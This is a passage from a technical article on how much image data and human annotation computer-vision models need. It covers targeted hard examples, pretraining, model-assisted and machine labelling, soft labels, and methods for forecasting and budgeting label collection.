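Neither larger networks nor more random images fixed the weak spots. Accuracy rose quickly between 1,000 and 10,000 random images, and much more slowly after that. The researchers then added equal numbers of images from five hard groups, three of bicycles and two of bulky vehicles. Average precision on the bicycles rose from below 30 to above 50, with no loss on ordinary scenes. On the ordinary test set, 250 images from a hard group helped as much as 20,000 more random ones.

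A simpler approach is to collect any image on which the detector scores badly, whatever the cause. The researchers tested the detector on 150,000 random scenes and added up to 10,000 of those with low scores. Bicycles reached only about 43. Cars at unusual angles scored in the high 50s, versus the low 50s with the targeted images, but the five added groups had not included those angles. Knowing the cause therefore helped most on the groups the researchers had added.

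### Share or number?

Resnick and colleagues also added the hard groups to a larger base of 85,000 random images. Accuracy followed the same curve for both bases when plotted against the hard images' share of the training set, but not when plotted against their number. If 500 bicycle images were enough for the smaller base, the larger one would need about 4,250. A gap therefore becomes more expensive to close as a dataset grows, and adding random images can partly undo earlier targeted work.

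This conflicts with the day-and-night example, in which a group's error depends on how many images it has. The difference may come from the training method. Every detector trained for 90,000 steps, whatever the size of its dataset, so the share of bicycle images determined how often bicycles appeared in training. With longer training, the number of different images might have mattered more. A team could also try showing its rare images more often, which requires no new images, though in Rolf and colleagues' experiments this helped less than a better mix of images did.

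The larger uncertainty is whether the gains carry over to real roads. The training and test images both came from the simulator, and Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that simulated images still differ from real ones. Their method can't run on real photographs, because it has to change one object and redraw the scene. They also could not explain why adding images from one hard group improved results on others, such as when adding bulky vehicles helped with one kind of bicycle more than any number of random images did.

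### Real and generated images since then

Later studies have tested parts of the idea on real driving data, as Zheng and colleagues did with rare lane changes. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) looks for rare objects in real driving images using captions written by a model. Choosing images of bicycles and motorcycles improved detection of both, but the overall gain stayed the same. The basic method looks for objects that stand out as unusual, so it can miss classes that vary a lot in appearance, such as construction vehicles. One version therefore also includes possible target objects that don't stand out.

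Generated video avoids some of the simulator's artificial look. *M⁴World* (2026) describes a model that learns from ordinary driving recordings and generates new ones in which a user controls the objects. The paper adapts the model to a rare truck that hauls trees, using only a few real clips, and adds the generated clips to a detector's training data. The detector then found more of these trucks and performed about as well as before on ordinary scenes.

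This example covers only one kind of truck, and it still required real clips. But finding a few clips costs much less than finding a thousand. If one frame in 10,000 shows the truck and checking each frame costs a cent, finding ten examples costs about $1,000. The generated trucks may resemble those ten too closely, so the detector should be tested on real trucks that were not given to the generator.

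## Do pretrained models and machine-made labels reduce the number of images people must annotate?

Once a team has the right images, it can reduce labeling costs in two ways. It can start from a pretrained model, which needs fewer labels to reach a given accuracy, or it can have a model draft the labels and people check them.

### How a head start changes the curve

Pretraining works roughly like a stock of images that the model has already learned from. The classifier from the power-law example has an error of 5 + 40 × (n/1000)^(−0.3) percent after n annotated images. If pretraining is equivalent to 10,000 annotated images of the same task, the error becomes 5 + 40 × ((n + 10,000)/1000)^(−0.3) percent.

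| Annotated images | Error without pretraining | Error with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 24.5% |
| 2,000 | 37.5% | 24.0% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 21.3% |
| 100,000 | 15.0% | 14.8% |
| 1 million | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Going from 1,000 labels to 2,000 lowers error by 7.5 percentage points without pretraining and by half a point with it. The pretrained model starts with much lower error, and its curve looks flat early, while error is still far above its floor of 5%. By a million images, pretraining no longer gives any advantage.

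Detectors have behaved similarly. Emam and colleagues describe experiments on COCO in which detectors pretrained on ImageNet learned faster than detectors that started from random weights, but were no more accurate once both were fully trained. Pretraining clearly improved final accuracy only when the detectors had less than about a tenth of COCO's images.

Pretraining also helps most when it resembles the task. A network pretrained to predict the hashtags of 3.5 billion Instagram pictures became better at naming objects in COCO, but gained less at placing boxes precisely. Pretraining only on pictures whose hashtags matched the classes of the final task worked better than using all of them. When researchers replaced half of the hashtags at random, accuracy on the final task fell by only 7% to 14%. Emam and colleagues conclude that labelling money is generally better spent on a team's own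 task than on cleaning the pretraining data.

### What a model pretrained without labels is worth

Most of that evidence is from before 2021, when pretraining usually relied on some kind of label. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that learned from images alone, so that its features are not tied to any one task. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, and its developers trained smaller networks to copy it.

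In *Adapting a Vision Foundation Model for Fracture Characterization in Acoustic Image Logs*, Wang, Ma and Wu (2026) tested how many labels a pretrained model saves in a specialist field. Geologists map cracks in borehole walls from images made with reflected sound, and marking the cracks takes an expert a long time. The researchers used 80 of their 120 labelled images for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing. The test images came from six boreholes that appeared in neither of the other sets. They adapted a version of DINOv3 pretrained on satellite images and compared it with three networks trained from scratch.

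With 80 training images, DINOv3's outlines had an average IoU of 0.624 with the experts' outlines, compared with 0.545 for a U-Net, the best network trained from scratch. With only 40 images, DINOv3 reached 0.571, still higher than the U-Net trained on 80. Its IoU also fell less on unfamiliar boreholes, dropping by 0.03 between the validation and test images, while the other networks' IoU dropped by 0.07 to 0.10.

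The lead from pretraining disappeared with very few images, although a head start should matter most when labels are scarcest. The U-Net had the best overlap with five training images, and another network trained from scratch had the best with ten. Updating all of a large network on five examples may damage what it learned in pretraining. The ranking also depends on the measure, because overlap penalizes a thin crack drawn slightly too wide. On a score for how well each network found natural fractures and measured their depth and angle, DINOv3 got 47 with five images, and none of the others got above 33 even with 80.

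Few teams train from scratch today, though, so the comparison overstates DINOv3's practical benefit. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues, 2026), from the tyre maker Michelin and a French university, used a tougher baseline, a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. It compared this with the same network design pretrained to copy DINOv3, after adapting both versions to four tasks. The scores are average overlap for the steel and rubber-ring tasks, and average precision for the other two.

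| Task | Training images | ImageNet pretraining | DINOv3 pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining flaws in steel | 5,332 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| Outlining flaws in rubber rings | 158 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| Outlining aircraft in aerial photographs | 4,474 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| Finding flaws in X-rays of metal castings | 706 | 29.7 | 27.8 |

Pretraining on more than a billion unlabelled photographs instead of 1.3 million labelled ones raised scores by one to two points on colour images and lowered them by two on X-rays. These are single training runs, so differences this small could partly be chance. For the rubber rings, if error falls with c = 0.3 and no floor, the 2.3-point gain is equivalent to adding about 36% more images, or some 55 pictures of rings. When the researchers kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only the parts added for the task, the DINOv3 version scored 7.9 on the X-rays and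 the ImageNet version 21.3. Pretraining on web photographs apparently helps little with X-rays, and using more of them doesn't necessarily produce a better starting model.

### Bridge damage from 1,000 to 4,000 examples

Yasuno (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority*, tested a pretrained model in the range where more training data barely improves it. Engineers in Japan must inspect every road bridge up close every five years, and they record each inspection in photographs with written notes. Yasuno trained LLaVA-1.5, an open model that could already describe images in general, to write such notes. He used 1,000 to 4,000 pairs of photographs and notes, holding back a fifth of each set for validation. He then scored how close in meaning the model's notes were to the engineers' on about 800 test photographs, where 1 would be identical.

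| Pairs | Validation loss | Similarity to the engineers' notes | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.135 | 0.649 | 1.4 hours |
| 2,000 | 3.073 | 0.685 | 2.9 hours |
| 3,000 | 3.073 | 0.691 | 4.5 hours |
| 4,000 | 3.067 | 0.674 | 6.3 hours |

About nine tenths of the total fall in validation loss came between 1,000 and 2,000 pairs. Yasuno concludes from the drop in similarity at 4,000 pairs that curated, mid-sized data beat larger, noisier data. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because all four sets came from the same pool through the same filters, so the largest should be no noisier than the rest. He trained only one model per size, so chance differences between runs could explain the 0.017 drop. Each size also had its own validation images, so the losses are only roughly comparable.

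The plateau is more believable, and some of it probably comes from the notes. Engineers disagree about how severe damage is, and their notes mention things a single photograph can't show, such as changes since the last inspection. No number of extra pairs would teach a model to predict those. Yasuno also trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original model fixed, so a more thorough adaptation might have delayed the plateau.

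### Propose, correct, retrain

Pretrained models can also do part of the annotators' work. In model-assisted labelling, a model proposes annotations for a batch of images, people correct them, and the model retrains on the corrected batch before proposing annotations for the next. Meta's Segment Anything, a 2023 model that outlines whatever object a user indicates, was developed this way, and its training set has more than a billion outlines. At the 79 seconds per outline that COCO's workers took, drawing a billion by hand would take 22 million hours, or a year's work for 11,000 people. Other labelling tools now use later versions of the model.

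Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning*, tracked each round as they labelled 100 flowcharts and 100 phone screenshots, five at a time. In each round, a detector proposed boxes and a second model filled in descriptions. A person corrected both, and the models then retrained on everything labelled so far.

In the first five rounds on flowcharts, the detector's confidence was too low for it to propose any labels, so people labelled 25 images entirely by hand. The share of proposals that people accepted unchanged then rose to nearly 100%. On screenshots, that share rose from zero to 77% by the twentieth round.

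Those acceptance rates overstate the saving because they count only the elements the model proposed. People still had to complete about 20% of the flowchart elements themselves, and 41% of the screenshot elements in the last round. If accepting a proposal took no time and every other element took as long as before, the loop would save at most 80% of the work on flowcharts and 59% on screenshots. The time per image fell over the rounds, but some of that may have been due to practice, since the comparison is between the same annotators' early and late rounds.

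The tool also has a checker that flags suspicious annotations for review. The researchers trained it on correct boxes that they had shifted or given the wrong class. On screenshots, the 1% of boxes it ranked most suspicious contained about three times as many errors as a random 1%. But it checks one box at a time, so it can't flag an object that nobody boxed, and in COCO missing boxes were far more common than wrong classes.

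### Better boxes from a general model

A detector trained on only a few labelled images often names objects correctly before it can place boxes well, so annotators spend the early rounds correcting box positions. *Foundation-Assisted Active Learning for Object Detection Annotation* (Zhang, Zumbrun and colleagues, 2026) uses pretrained models to position the boxes in satellite and aerial images. One model proposes regions that might contain any kind of object, and SAM 2, the second version of Segment Anything, outlines what is in each region to give a tight box. If the SAM 2 box overlaps enough with the detector's box, it replaces that box and keeps the detector's name for the object.

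With 20 labelled images of ships, this swap raised the detection score from about 22% to 57%, counting only boxes with an IoU of at least 0.75 as correct. With 30 images the gain was smaller, from 45% to 61%, as one would expect if the extra images helped the detector learn to place its own boxes.

The researchers also used the general models to decide which images people should label next. They matched the detector's boxes to SAM 2's and gave each object an uncertainty of

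1 − 2sm / (s + m)

where s is the detector's confidence in the name and m measures how well the two boxes agree. If both are 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.1. If the detector is just as sure of the name but m is only 0.3, it rises to 0.55, so a confident name can't hide a badly placed box. From the most uncertain images, the method then picked those whose objects looked least like the ones already labelled.

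On a collection of aerial images with many classes, 300 images chosen this way gave an mAP of 11.3, compared with 4.0 for 300 random ones. Even 50 chosen images did slightly better than 300 random ones, with an mAP of 4.7. Choosing 300 images by the detector's own uncertainty did worse than random selection, with an mAP of 1.3. The gains are much larger than the few percent that Werner and colleagues measured for active learning on balanced photographs, probably because this detector was so weak at the start. An mAP of 11.3 is still far too low for most uses. The researchers counted images rather than hours, so the study doesn't show how much annotator time the method saves.

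### When nobody checks the labels

A team could also skip the correction step and use the model's labels, called pseudo-labels, in place of human ones. A model tends to make the same mistake on similar images, so its errors do the same lasting harm as systematic human errors.

In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on six datasets, using either the original human labels or labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a third version, human labels replaced the GPT-4o labels that the model itself rated most likely to be wrong. The table gives the accuracy of the trained models, and the last column uses the better of two ways of adjusting the training.

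| Dataset | Human labels only | Machine labels only | Share of labels checked | Machine labels with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 88.7% | 81.6% | 12% | 88.0% |
| Pictures of clothing | 93.0% | 82.9% | 22% | 89.7% |
| Car models | 87.9% | 83.7% | 10% | 86.2% |
| Emotions in short texts | 81.8% | 79.0% | 18% | 81.4% |
| Irony in short texts | 70.2% | 60.7% | 34% | 68.5% |
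| Questions about medical scans | 67.8% | 61.0% | 30% | 67.7% |

Training on machine labels alone lowered scores by 3 to 10 points. GPT-4o mislabeled between 10% and 22% of the images in each of the three image-classification sets, and the trained models lost about half that many points. Checking between a tenth and a third of the labels cut the loss to between 0.1 and 3.3 points.

How the checked labels enter the training matters too. If a program sends each image to a person with probability π, one approach is to compute the loss from the machine's label and, for each checked image, add

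(loss with the human label − loss with the machine's label) / π

Dividing by π, the chance that an image is checked, lets each checked image represent similar unchecked ones, and on average the result equals the loss if humans had labeled every image. But an image that had a 2% chance of being checked then counts 50 times, and a few such images can dominate the training. When the researchers set π in proportion to the estimated risk of error, accuracy at identifying car models fell to 11.5%. When they checked every label above a cut-off risk instead, accuracy stayed at 86%.

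The shares in the table are a best case because the researchers set each one equal to GPT-4o's true error rate, which a real team wouldn't know. A team could estimate the rate by labelling a random sample by hand. With 400 images, it could estimate an error rate of 12% to within about three percentage points. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, so the share that needs checking has probably fallen.

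The experiment also assumed that the checkers were right, because it used the datasets' own labels as the corrections. Real reviewers tend to accept what a machine suggests, which psychologists call automation bias. Accepting a plausible proposal takes one click, while rejecting it takes thought and work, and reviewers pay less attention after many good proposals in a row. An acceptance rate near 100% can therefore mean that the model is good or that the reviewers have stopped checking carefully. A team can find out which by having people label some images without seeing the proposals, or by including a few proposals that it knows are wrong.

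Lin, Shi and colleagues tested only classification and questions with a fixed set of answers, where every image gets some label. In object detection, a model can also miss objects, and a reviewer who looks only at the proposed boxes won't notice. On one collection of aerial images with many tiny, crowded objects, SAM 2 missed 12% of the objects even with up to 200 boxes per image, and 41% of the objects had no closely fitting box. The shares in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much checking machine-made boxes need.

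### Soft labels from a teacher

A machine can also give a more detailed label than a person would. Instead of one class name, a "teacher" model can give a probability for every class, such as 70% tabby cat, 25% tiger cat and 5% everything else, which is called a soft label. Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) used soft labels to test how much the choice of training images matters in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*.

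The researchers trained a small network on 50 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about 4% of the dataset. They chose the images in several ways and trained on each set with ordinary labels, with one soft label per image, and with abundant soft labels. For abundant soft labels, the teacher model labelled each new version of the images that the training program made by cropping or mixing them.

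| How the images were chosen | Ordinary labels | One soft label per image | Abundant soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 28.5% | 48.5% | 58.1% |
| The hardest | 7.0% | 44.1% | 58.2% |
| The easiest, by a different score | 17.7% | 46.4% | 59.1% |
| The best level of difficulty for this size | 38.1% | 48.8% | 59.2% |

The choice of images changed accuracy by 31 points with ordinary labels but by about one point with abundant soft labels. With abundant soft labels, every set came close to the 62.5% that the network reached on all of ImageNet with the same amount of computing. Choice still mattered a little with only ten images per class, where accuracy ranged from 29% to 36%.

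The likely reason is that the teacher supplies information missing from the images. If a crop of a dog photograph shows only grass, its ordinary label is still "dog", but the teacher's label can reflect that no dog is visible. The teacher can also override a wrong label, which would explain why the hardest images, many of them probably mislabelled or ambiguous, recovered so completely.

Data quality still matters here, because the teacher had itself learned from the original dataset, with its 1.3 million labels. A company that already has an accurate large model and wants a small one for a camera could train the small one on a modest number of unlabelled photographs. Dey and colleagues point out that the result would also help somebody copy a competitor's model by querying it repeatedly. A team with a new kind of defect and no teacher still needs ordinary labels, and a poor choice of images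 then does a lot of harm.

### Is human annotation still indispensable?

In a 2021 survey, Emam and colleagues, who worked at a labelling company, argued that as long as teams pretrain a model and then adapt it, they will need human labels for the adaptation. This is a more careful position than the survey's subtitle suggests. They accepted that learning without labels could dramatically reduce the number of annotations, and they expected the cost of annotation to fall in the long run. They also argued that safety-critical applications would need a large labelled set of their own, however good the pretraining.

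The first claim has held up so far, since people's labels trained, corrected or at least scored the models in all of these studies. The second holds only in part. A large labelled set is still worth having, because the advantage from pretraining shrinks as labels accumulate, but people no longer have to make most of the labels. In the tests with GPT-4o, having people label between a tenth and a third of the images recovered most of the accuracy, at least for classification. Some labels could already come from elsewhere in 2021, when Emam and colleagues described a model for outlining street scenes that learned from a third of the real images plus scenes from a video game, whose labels are free. It beat a model trained on all the real images. Adding the real images still raised the score by more than 20 points over training on the game scenes alone.

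Human annotation is most clearly needed for test sets. A model that copied GPT-4o perfectly would score 100% on test labels made by GPT-4o, but about 88% on CIFAR-10's human labels. When a model makes the same mistakes as the test labels, the score doesn't count them as errors, as happened in the KITTI benchmark.

People also have to decide what the labels mean, such as when a view of Mount Fuji counts as cloudy rather than obscured, or how much rust makes a girder urgent. One model with one set of instructions probably labels images more consistently than 22 students do, but it will apply a wrong convention as consistently as a right one.

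Models that propose labels handle rare cases poorly, as search programs do, so annotators probably do more good by searching images where a model found few objects than by confirming its boxes around ordinary cars.

Results vary across expert domains. A model trained with human answers to 30% of the questions about medical scans came within 0.1 points of one trained with human answers to all of them. In the borehole images, the adapted DINOv3 did well on natural fractures but poorly on the cracks that drilling causes. It missed about a third of the ones experts had marked, and 83% to 88% of the drilling cracks it reported matched none of the experts' marks. Some of the traces are ambiguous even to experts, so a geologist has to check each candidate.

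## How can a team tell when to stop annotating?

Many teams use whatever images they have or stop when the learning curve looks flat. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Machine Learning Model for Cervical Vertebra-Based Skeletal Maturity* (2026) used all 523 eligible X-rays from one institution and did not calculate a sample size in advance, noting that standard methods for doing so with medical images remain limited. *Automated measurement of Little’s Irregularity Index on intraoral photographs* (2026) judged 225 training photographs of teeth sufficient because the curve flattened at around 90. A more careful approach is to set a target score and estimate how many images are needed to reach it.

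### Forecasting the requirement

At NVIDIA, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues turned this question into a procedure in *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022):

1. Label an initial set of images, train the model on up to ten growing subsets of it, and score each version.
2. Fit a curve to the scores.
3. Solve for the smallest dataset at which the curve reaches the target.
4. Collect and label that many images, then retrain and score the model.
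5. If the score falls short, add the new point, refit the curve and collect again.

The researchers tried four curves, including a power law, each with three adjustable numbers (a, b and d). The curves' errors mostly ran in a consistent direction.

| Curve | Score with n images | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | a × n^b + d | Too few images |
| Logarithmic | a × ln(n + b) + d | Too few images |
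| Algebraic root | 100n / (1 + \|a × n\|^b)^(1/b) + d | Too few images |
| Arctangent | (200/π) × arctan(a × n × π/2 + b) + d | Too many images |

It is hard to forecast how many images a target score requires because learning curves flatten as the dataset grows, so a small error in the predicted score becomes a large error in the number of images. On ImageNet, the researchers' network needed about 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Curves fitted to the first 600,000 images predicted its accuracy to within 1 to 6%, but their estimates of the number of images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000. In the power-law example with 100,000 images, one percentage point of accuracy corresponds to about 42,000 images.

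The curve that predicts scores best can give the worst estimate of how many images to order. When fitted to only a tenth of ImageNet, the arctangent curve missed later scores by about 3 points on average, while the other curves missed by 17 to 60. But it flattens so early that a team following it would have ordered about 4.5 million images in the first round, five times as many as it needed.

Mahmood and colleagues therefore advise planning for up to five rounds of collection. They simulated the process on seven combinations of dataset and task, usually starting from 10% of the images. In the worst case on ImageNet, a team relying on the power law had 43% of the images it needed after one round and 85% after five.

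To close the remaining gap, they add a correction factor that sets the target score slightly above the real one. They chose its size by simulating collection on CIFAR-10, where they already had all the labels, and raising the factor until the procedure met every target. They used the same factor on the other datasets. With five rounds of collection, the three optimistic curves led to collecting 1.03 to 2.5 times the minimum number of images.

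The correction is risky when there is time for only one round. On one driving task, a team using the power law alone would have collected 58% of the images it needed, and with the correction it would have collected about 25 times too many. When only one round is possible, the researchers suggest fitting eight kinds of curve and using the lowest and highest estimates as bounds. For a 3D object detector, the true requirement fell within the bounds 88% of the time, but the bounds ranged from about half the requirement to 31 times it, which is too wide to set a budget.

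The simulations were also easier than a real project because every batch came from the same dataset and the model never changed. A real team often switches to a better network between rounds or deliberately collects different images, and either change produces a new learning curve.

### What newer forecasts add

*How much data do you need?* (Mühlenstädt and Frtunikj, 2024) accounts for the mix of images by replacing the total number of images in the curve with a weighted sum of the images in each class, so an extra cat could count for more than an extra truck. Estimating the weights on CIFAR-10 took 270 training runs before any validation, with 30 different mixes at each of nine dataset sizes. That is feasible with tiny photographs but would take a long time for a detector that needs hours per training run.

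Medical researchers have worked on forecasting how many labels they need from very small pilots, since their labels cost the most. Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, studied 21 findings in chest X-rays. They kept four pretrained networks fixed and trained only a final layer to recognise each finding. They fitted a power law to runs with at most 50 positive cases, plus five normal images for each, and used it to estimate how many positive cases would bring the AUC to 0.90.

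The forecast depended heavily on the network. For fluid in the lungs, it was 15 cases with a network pretrained on chest X-rays and their text, and 510 with ResNet-50, which was pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. For 16 of the 21 findings, the forecast for ResNet-50 was over a million cases or no finite number. Part of this gap arose because the networks were kept fixed, so ResNet-50 could not adapt to X-rays. Still, a team that gets such a high forecast should try another pretrained network before labeling more images.

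The forecasts for individual findings are less trustworthy than the comparison. For collapsed lung tissue, the best-suited network was predicted to need 67 cases, but it reached an AUC of only 0.81 when trained on all the available cases. Unless the dataset held fewer than 67 cases of this common finding, the forecast was wrong. The fitting method may be part of the reason, since Nechaev and colleagues required every curve to level off between 0.8 and 1.

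*How Many Labels Are Enough?* (Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi, 2026) uses forecasting to choose between active learning methods. Its tool fits a curve from *To Label or Not to Label* (2025) to a pilot for each of nine ways of choosing images. It then drops any method predicted to level off below the target and calculates how many labels each of the others would need. On brain scans, the recommended method needed 895 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,800 for random choice.

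The tool also calculates how much the number of labels changes if the target moves by five points either way, with the upper end capped just below the predicted ceiling. For random selection on the brain scans, the difference was 7,107 labels, more than the 5,000 images in the training set. It is useful to know this difference before writing a target into a contract, because a few points that seem minor can require more labeling than the rest of the project.

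The study is a weak test of forecasting, though. The largest pilot covered 30% of the images, or about 2,100 of the fetal ultrasound pictures, where the recommended method needed only 435 labels to reach its target, so the curve had already passed the target within the pilot. On the two datasets that needed more labels than the pilot contained, the requirement was only about 15% larger than the pilot. The predicted ceilings were also unreliable. For one method on the ultrasound pictures, the predicted ceiling was 89.6%, but the method reached 91.9% with all the images.

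In *Deep learning for deep learning performance*, Lee, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the next points on a learning curve, instead of choosing a formula for the curve. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were off by an average of about 0.007 for outlines of bowel polyps and at least 0.015 for brain tumours. But the polyp curves took 200 training runs, and the predictions were most accurate once the models had trained on at least half of the images, when a team has already paid for most of the labels.

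Learning curves are not always smooth. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) found that about 14% of learning curves significantly broke the usual pattern, either because more data made the model worse or because the gains did not shrink steadily. The study used tabular data, not images, so the share for image models may be quite different.

Sgarro, Mendikowski and colleagues (2026), in *CNN Sample-Size Effects Across Biomedical Datasets*, trained 39 small networks on four sets of medical images. The networks' ranking on part of the data never reliably predicted their ranking on all of it, even when that part was 80%. On the brain scans, 28 of the 39 networks scored at least two points lower with all the images than at their best smaller sample size. However, 19 of the networks lost exactly the same 23.3 points, which looks more like a training failure than an effect of data. The ranking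 result is more worrying for a team that picks its model on a small pilot and then forecasts from that model's learning curve.

Forecasts from pilot data are therefore still rough. The review *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes their accuracy as variable and cites better results when the pilot data is combined with similar data from outside sources.

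### Where the target comes from

A forecast of a model's score is useful only if the target score is well chosen. In *How Much Data are Enough?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) set targets for outlining structures in brain scans by measuring how far the Dice score drops when an outline is wrong only at the edges. The Dice score is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. They randomly added and removed a thin layer along the edges of the human outlines and scored the altered versions against the originals.

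| Structure | Target Dice score | Scans needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 0.977 | 210 |
| Tumour | 0.81 | 350 |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions | 0.63 | 48 |

A lesion is so small that a thin surface layer makes up much of its volume, so a score of 0.63 may be as good a result for lesions as 0.977 is for a whole brain. A team that required 0.9 for lesions might never reach it, however many scans it labeled. Published systems exceed all three targets, so the targets are acceptable scores rather than upper limits. They also depend on how thick a layer the researchers chose to disturb.

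The number of scans needed also depended on the training method. It rose from 48 to 125 when Wang and colleagues trained on randomly chosen blocks of each scan instead of blocks that systematically covered the lesions. Forecasts could be made from the first 20 scans for all three structures, but none was very accurate.

### Putting a price on falling short

The NVIDIA group's first procedure treats one image too many and one too few as equally bad. For most projects, they aren't. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, add the cost of missing the target. If each image costs c, the team already has q₀ images, and failure costs P, then ending up with q images has an expected cost of

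c × (q − q₀) + P × (1 − F(q))

where F(q) is the probability that q images are enough. One more image costs c. It makes a difference only if the requirement happens to be exactly that image, which has a probability of about f(q), the density of the requirement at q. In that case, it saves P. So the team should keep collecting as long as P × f(q) is greater than c, and stop where

f(q) = c / P

Setting the derivative of the expected cost to zero gives the same equation. If the density is bell-shaped, the equation has two solutions, one on each side of the peak, and the team wants the larger one. The expected cost reaches its maximum at the smaller one, because the team has paid for many images and will almost certainly still fail.

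Suppose a startup has no images yet, each one costs $1, and missing the target would lose it $1 million. Its estimate of how many images it needs follows a normal distribution with a mean of 200,000 and a standard deviation of 50,000. The density at the peak is 1 / (50,000 × √(2π)), or about 8 in a million, and under the rule the startup stops where the density has fallen to 1 in a million. This happens 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, at about 302,000 images, where the risk of falling short is 2%.

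| Images collected | Chance of falling short | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 50% | $700,000 |
| 250,000 | 16% | $409,000 |
| 302,000 | 2% | $323,000 |
| 350,000 | 0.1% | $351,000 |

Collecting 200,000 images, the best guess from a plain forecast, would be an expensive mistake. By the same rule, the cheapest option would be to collect nothing and accept the failure if missing the target cost less than about $290,000.

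A team can also use this framework to estimate how much a better forecast is worth. If the uncertainty were 100,000 images instead of 50,000, the startup should collect about 366,000 images, and its expected cost would rise to about $414,000. It could therefore spend up to about $90,000 on a pilot that halved the uncertainty.

A second round helps in a similar way. With the same numbers, the best plan is to collect about 227,000 images first and go up to 328,000 only if that batch falls short, which happens 30% of the time. This lowers the expected cost by $61,000, to about $262,000. The paper's formula leaves out the fixed cost of starting a round, such as rehiring drivers. Since the startup would pay to restart only 30% of the time, a second round is worth planning as long as restarting costs less than about $200,000.

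In practice, nobody knows the distribution of the data requirement. Mahmood and colleagues estimate it by resampling the points on the learning curve many times, fitting a power law to each sample, and collecting the resulting estimates. They compared their cost-based method with a single power-law fit. The table shows how often each method missed the target, over a range of targets. The last column shows how much the cost-based method overspent on new data with five rounds, counting only the cases in which it reached the target.

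| Task | Single fit, one round | Cost-based, one round | Single fit, five rounds | Cost-based, five rounds | Overspending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 100% | 60% | 86% | 29% | 3% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 56% | 4% | 48% | 2% | 19% |
| ImageNet | 99% | 37% | 56% | 2% | 10% |
| Outlining street scenes | 77% | 12% | 23% | 0% | 35% |
| Mapping roads from above | 95% | 52% | 62% | 0% | 4% |
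| Finding objects (PASCAL VOC) | 36% | 25% | 6% | 0% | 84% |

The improvement is large, and with five rounds the method missed almost no targets outside CIFAR-10. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the group's earlier correction factor had also met nearly every target with five rounds in its own tests.

With one round on CIFAR-10, the rule missed 60% of the targets, even though the researchers set the penalty at ten million times the price of an image, which should make the rule accept a risk well below 1%. The estimated distributions must have been too narrow or too low, probably because every resampled curve was a power law fitted to the same few points. If that shape is wrong, all the curves are wrong together. A cautious team could widen the distribution by including estimates from other curve shapes.

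The method extends to cases where some images cost more than others, such as images of rare and common classes. Mahmood and colleagues tested this by making half of CIFAR-100's classes more expensive than the other half. With five rounds, their method missed 24% to 38% of the targets, compared with 35% to 38% for curve fitting. With one round, it sometimes overspent heavily. In one setting, it overspent by an average of 42 times the minimum cost, even after the researchers removed the worst 1% of cases.

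### Finding out why a curve is flat

Before paying for a large final round, a team should find out whether the model needs more images. *Validation of musculoskeletal segmentation model with uncertainty estimation* reports Dice scores of 0.931, 0.941, 0.945 and 0.947 after training on 10, 20, 30 and 40 scans of the hip and thigh, with no significant difference between the last two. A power law fitted to these points levels off at about 0.956, so another 40 scans would add roughly 0.004. Four points can't fix the ceiling exactly, but they give the team an estimate of the gain it would be paying for. They don't explain why the scores level off, so a flat curve doesn't always mean that the work is done.

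| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too small | Train a network several times larger on a quarter, half and all of the images. See whether its curve still rises where the current one is flat. | Use the larger network, or one with better pretraining. |
| Noisy training labels | Have careful annotators redo 2,000 random training labels without seeing the originals. Train on those images alone, once with the old labels and once with the new. | Rewrite the instructions for errors that repeat, and relabel the classes they affect. |
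| Faulty test labels | Have experts re-annotate 200 of the model's supposed errors and 200 of its supposed successes, without showing them the model's answers. | Correct the test set, and lower the target if experts can't agree. |
| Missing situations | Score each situation separately, such as night, each camera or each class. Multiply its error by its share of use. | Collect images of the situations that add most to the total. |
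| Redundant images | Train on equal numbers of labels, taken once from many videos or places and once from a few. | Label fewer frames per video and record in new places. |

A team should check the test labels first, because every other test relies on the score. Suppose a model gets 800 of 10,000 test images wrong, an error of 8%. Experts re-annotate 200 of the 800 and agree with the model on 60, which suggests that about 30% of the 800, or 240 images, have wrong test labels. They also re-annotate 200 of the 9,200 images scored as correct and find two where the model and the label share a mistake, which suggests about 92 hidden errors. The true error is then roughly 6.5%. Two cases are too few to estimate the hidden errors precisely, but leaving them out would have given 5.6%, which is too low.

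Scoring each situation separately takes almost no extra work if the test images have tags for time, place and weather and include enough examples of the rare situations.

To test whether the model is too small, the team needs a larger network's results at several dataset sizes. A larger network usually scores somewhat higher anyway, so the test is whether its score rises faster as images are added. In the polyp experiments by Lee and colleagues, the deeper networks were clearly better only with more than about 30% of the images, so a comparison on a small pilot would have missed most of the difference.

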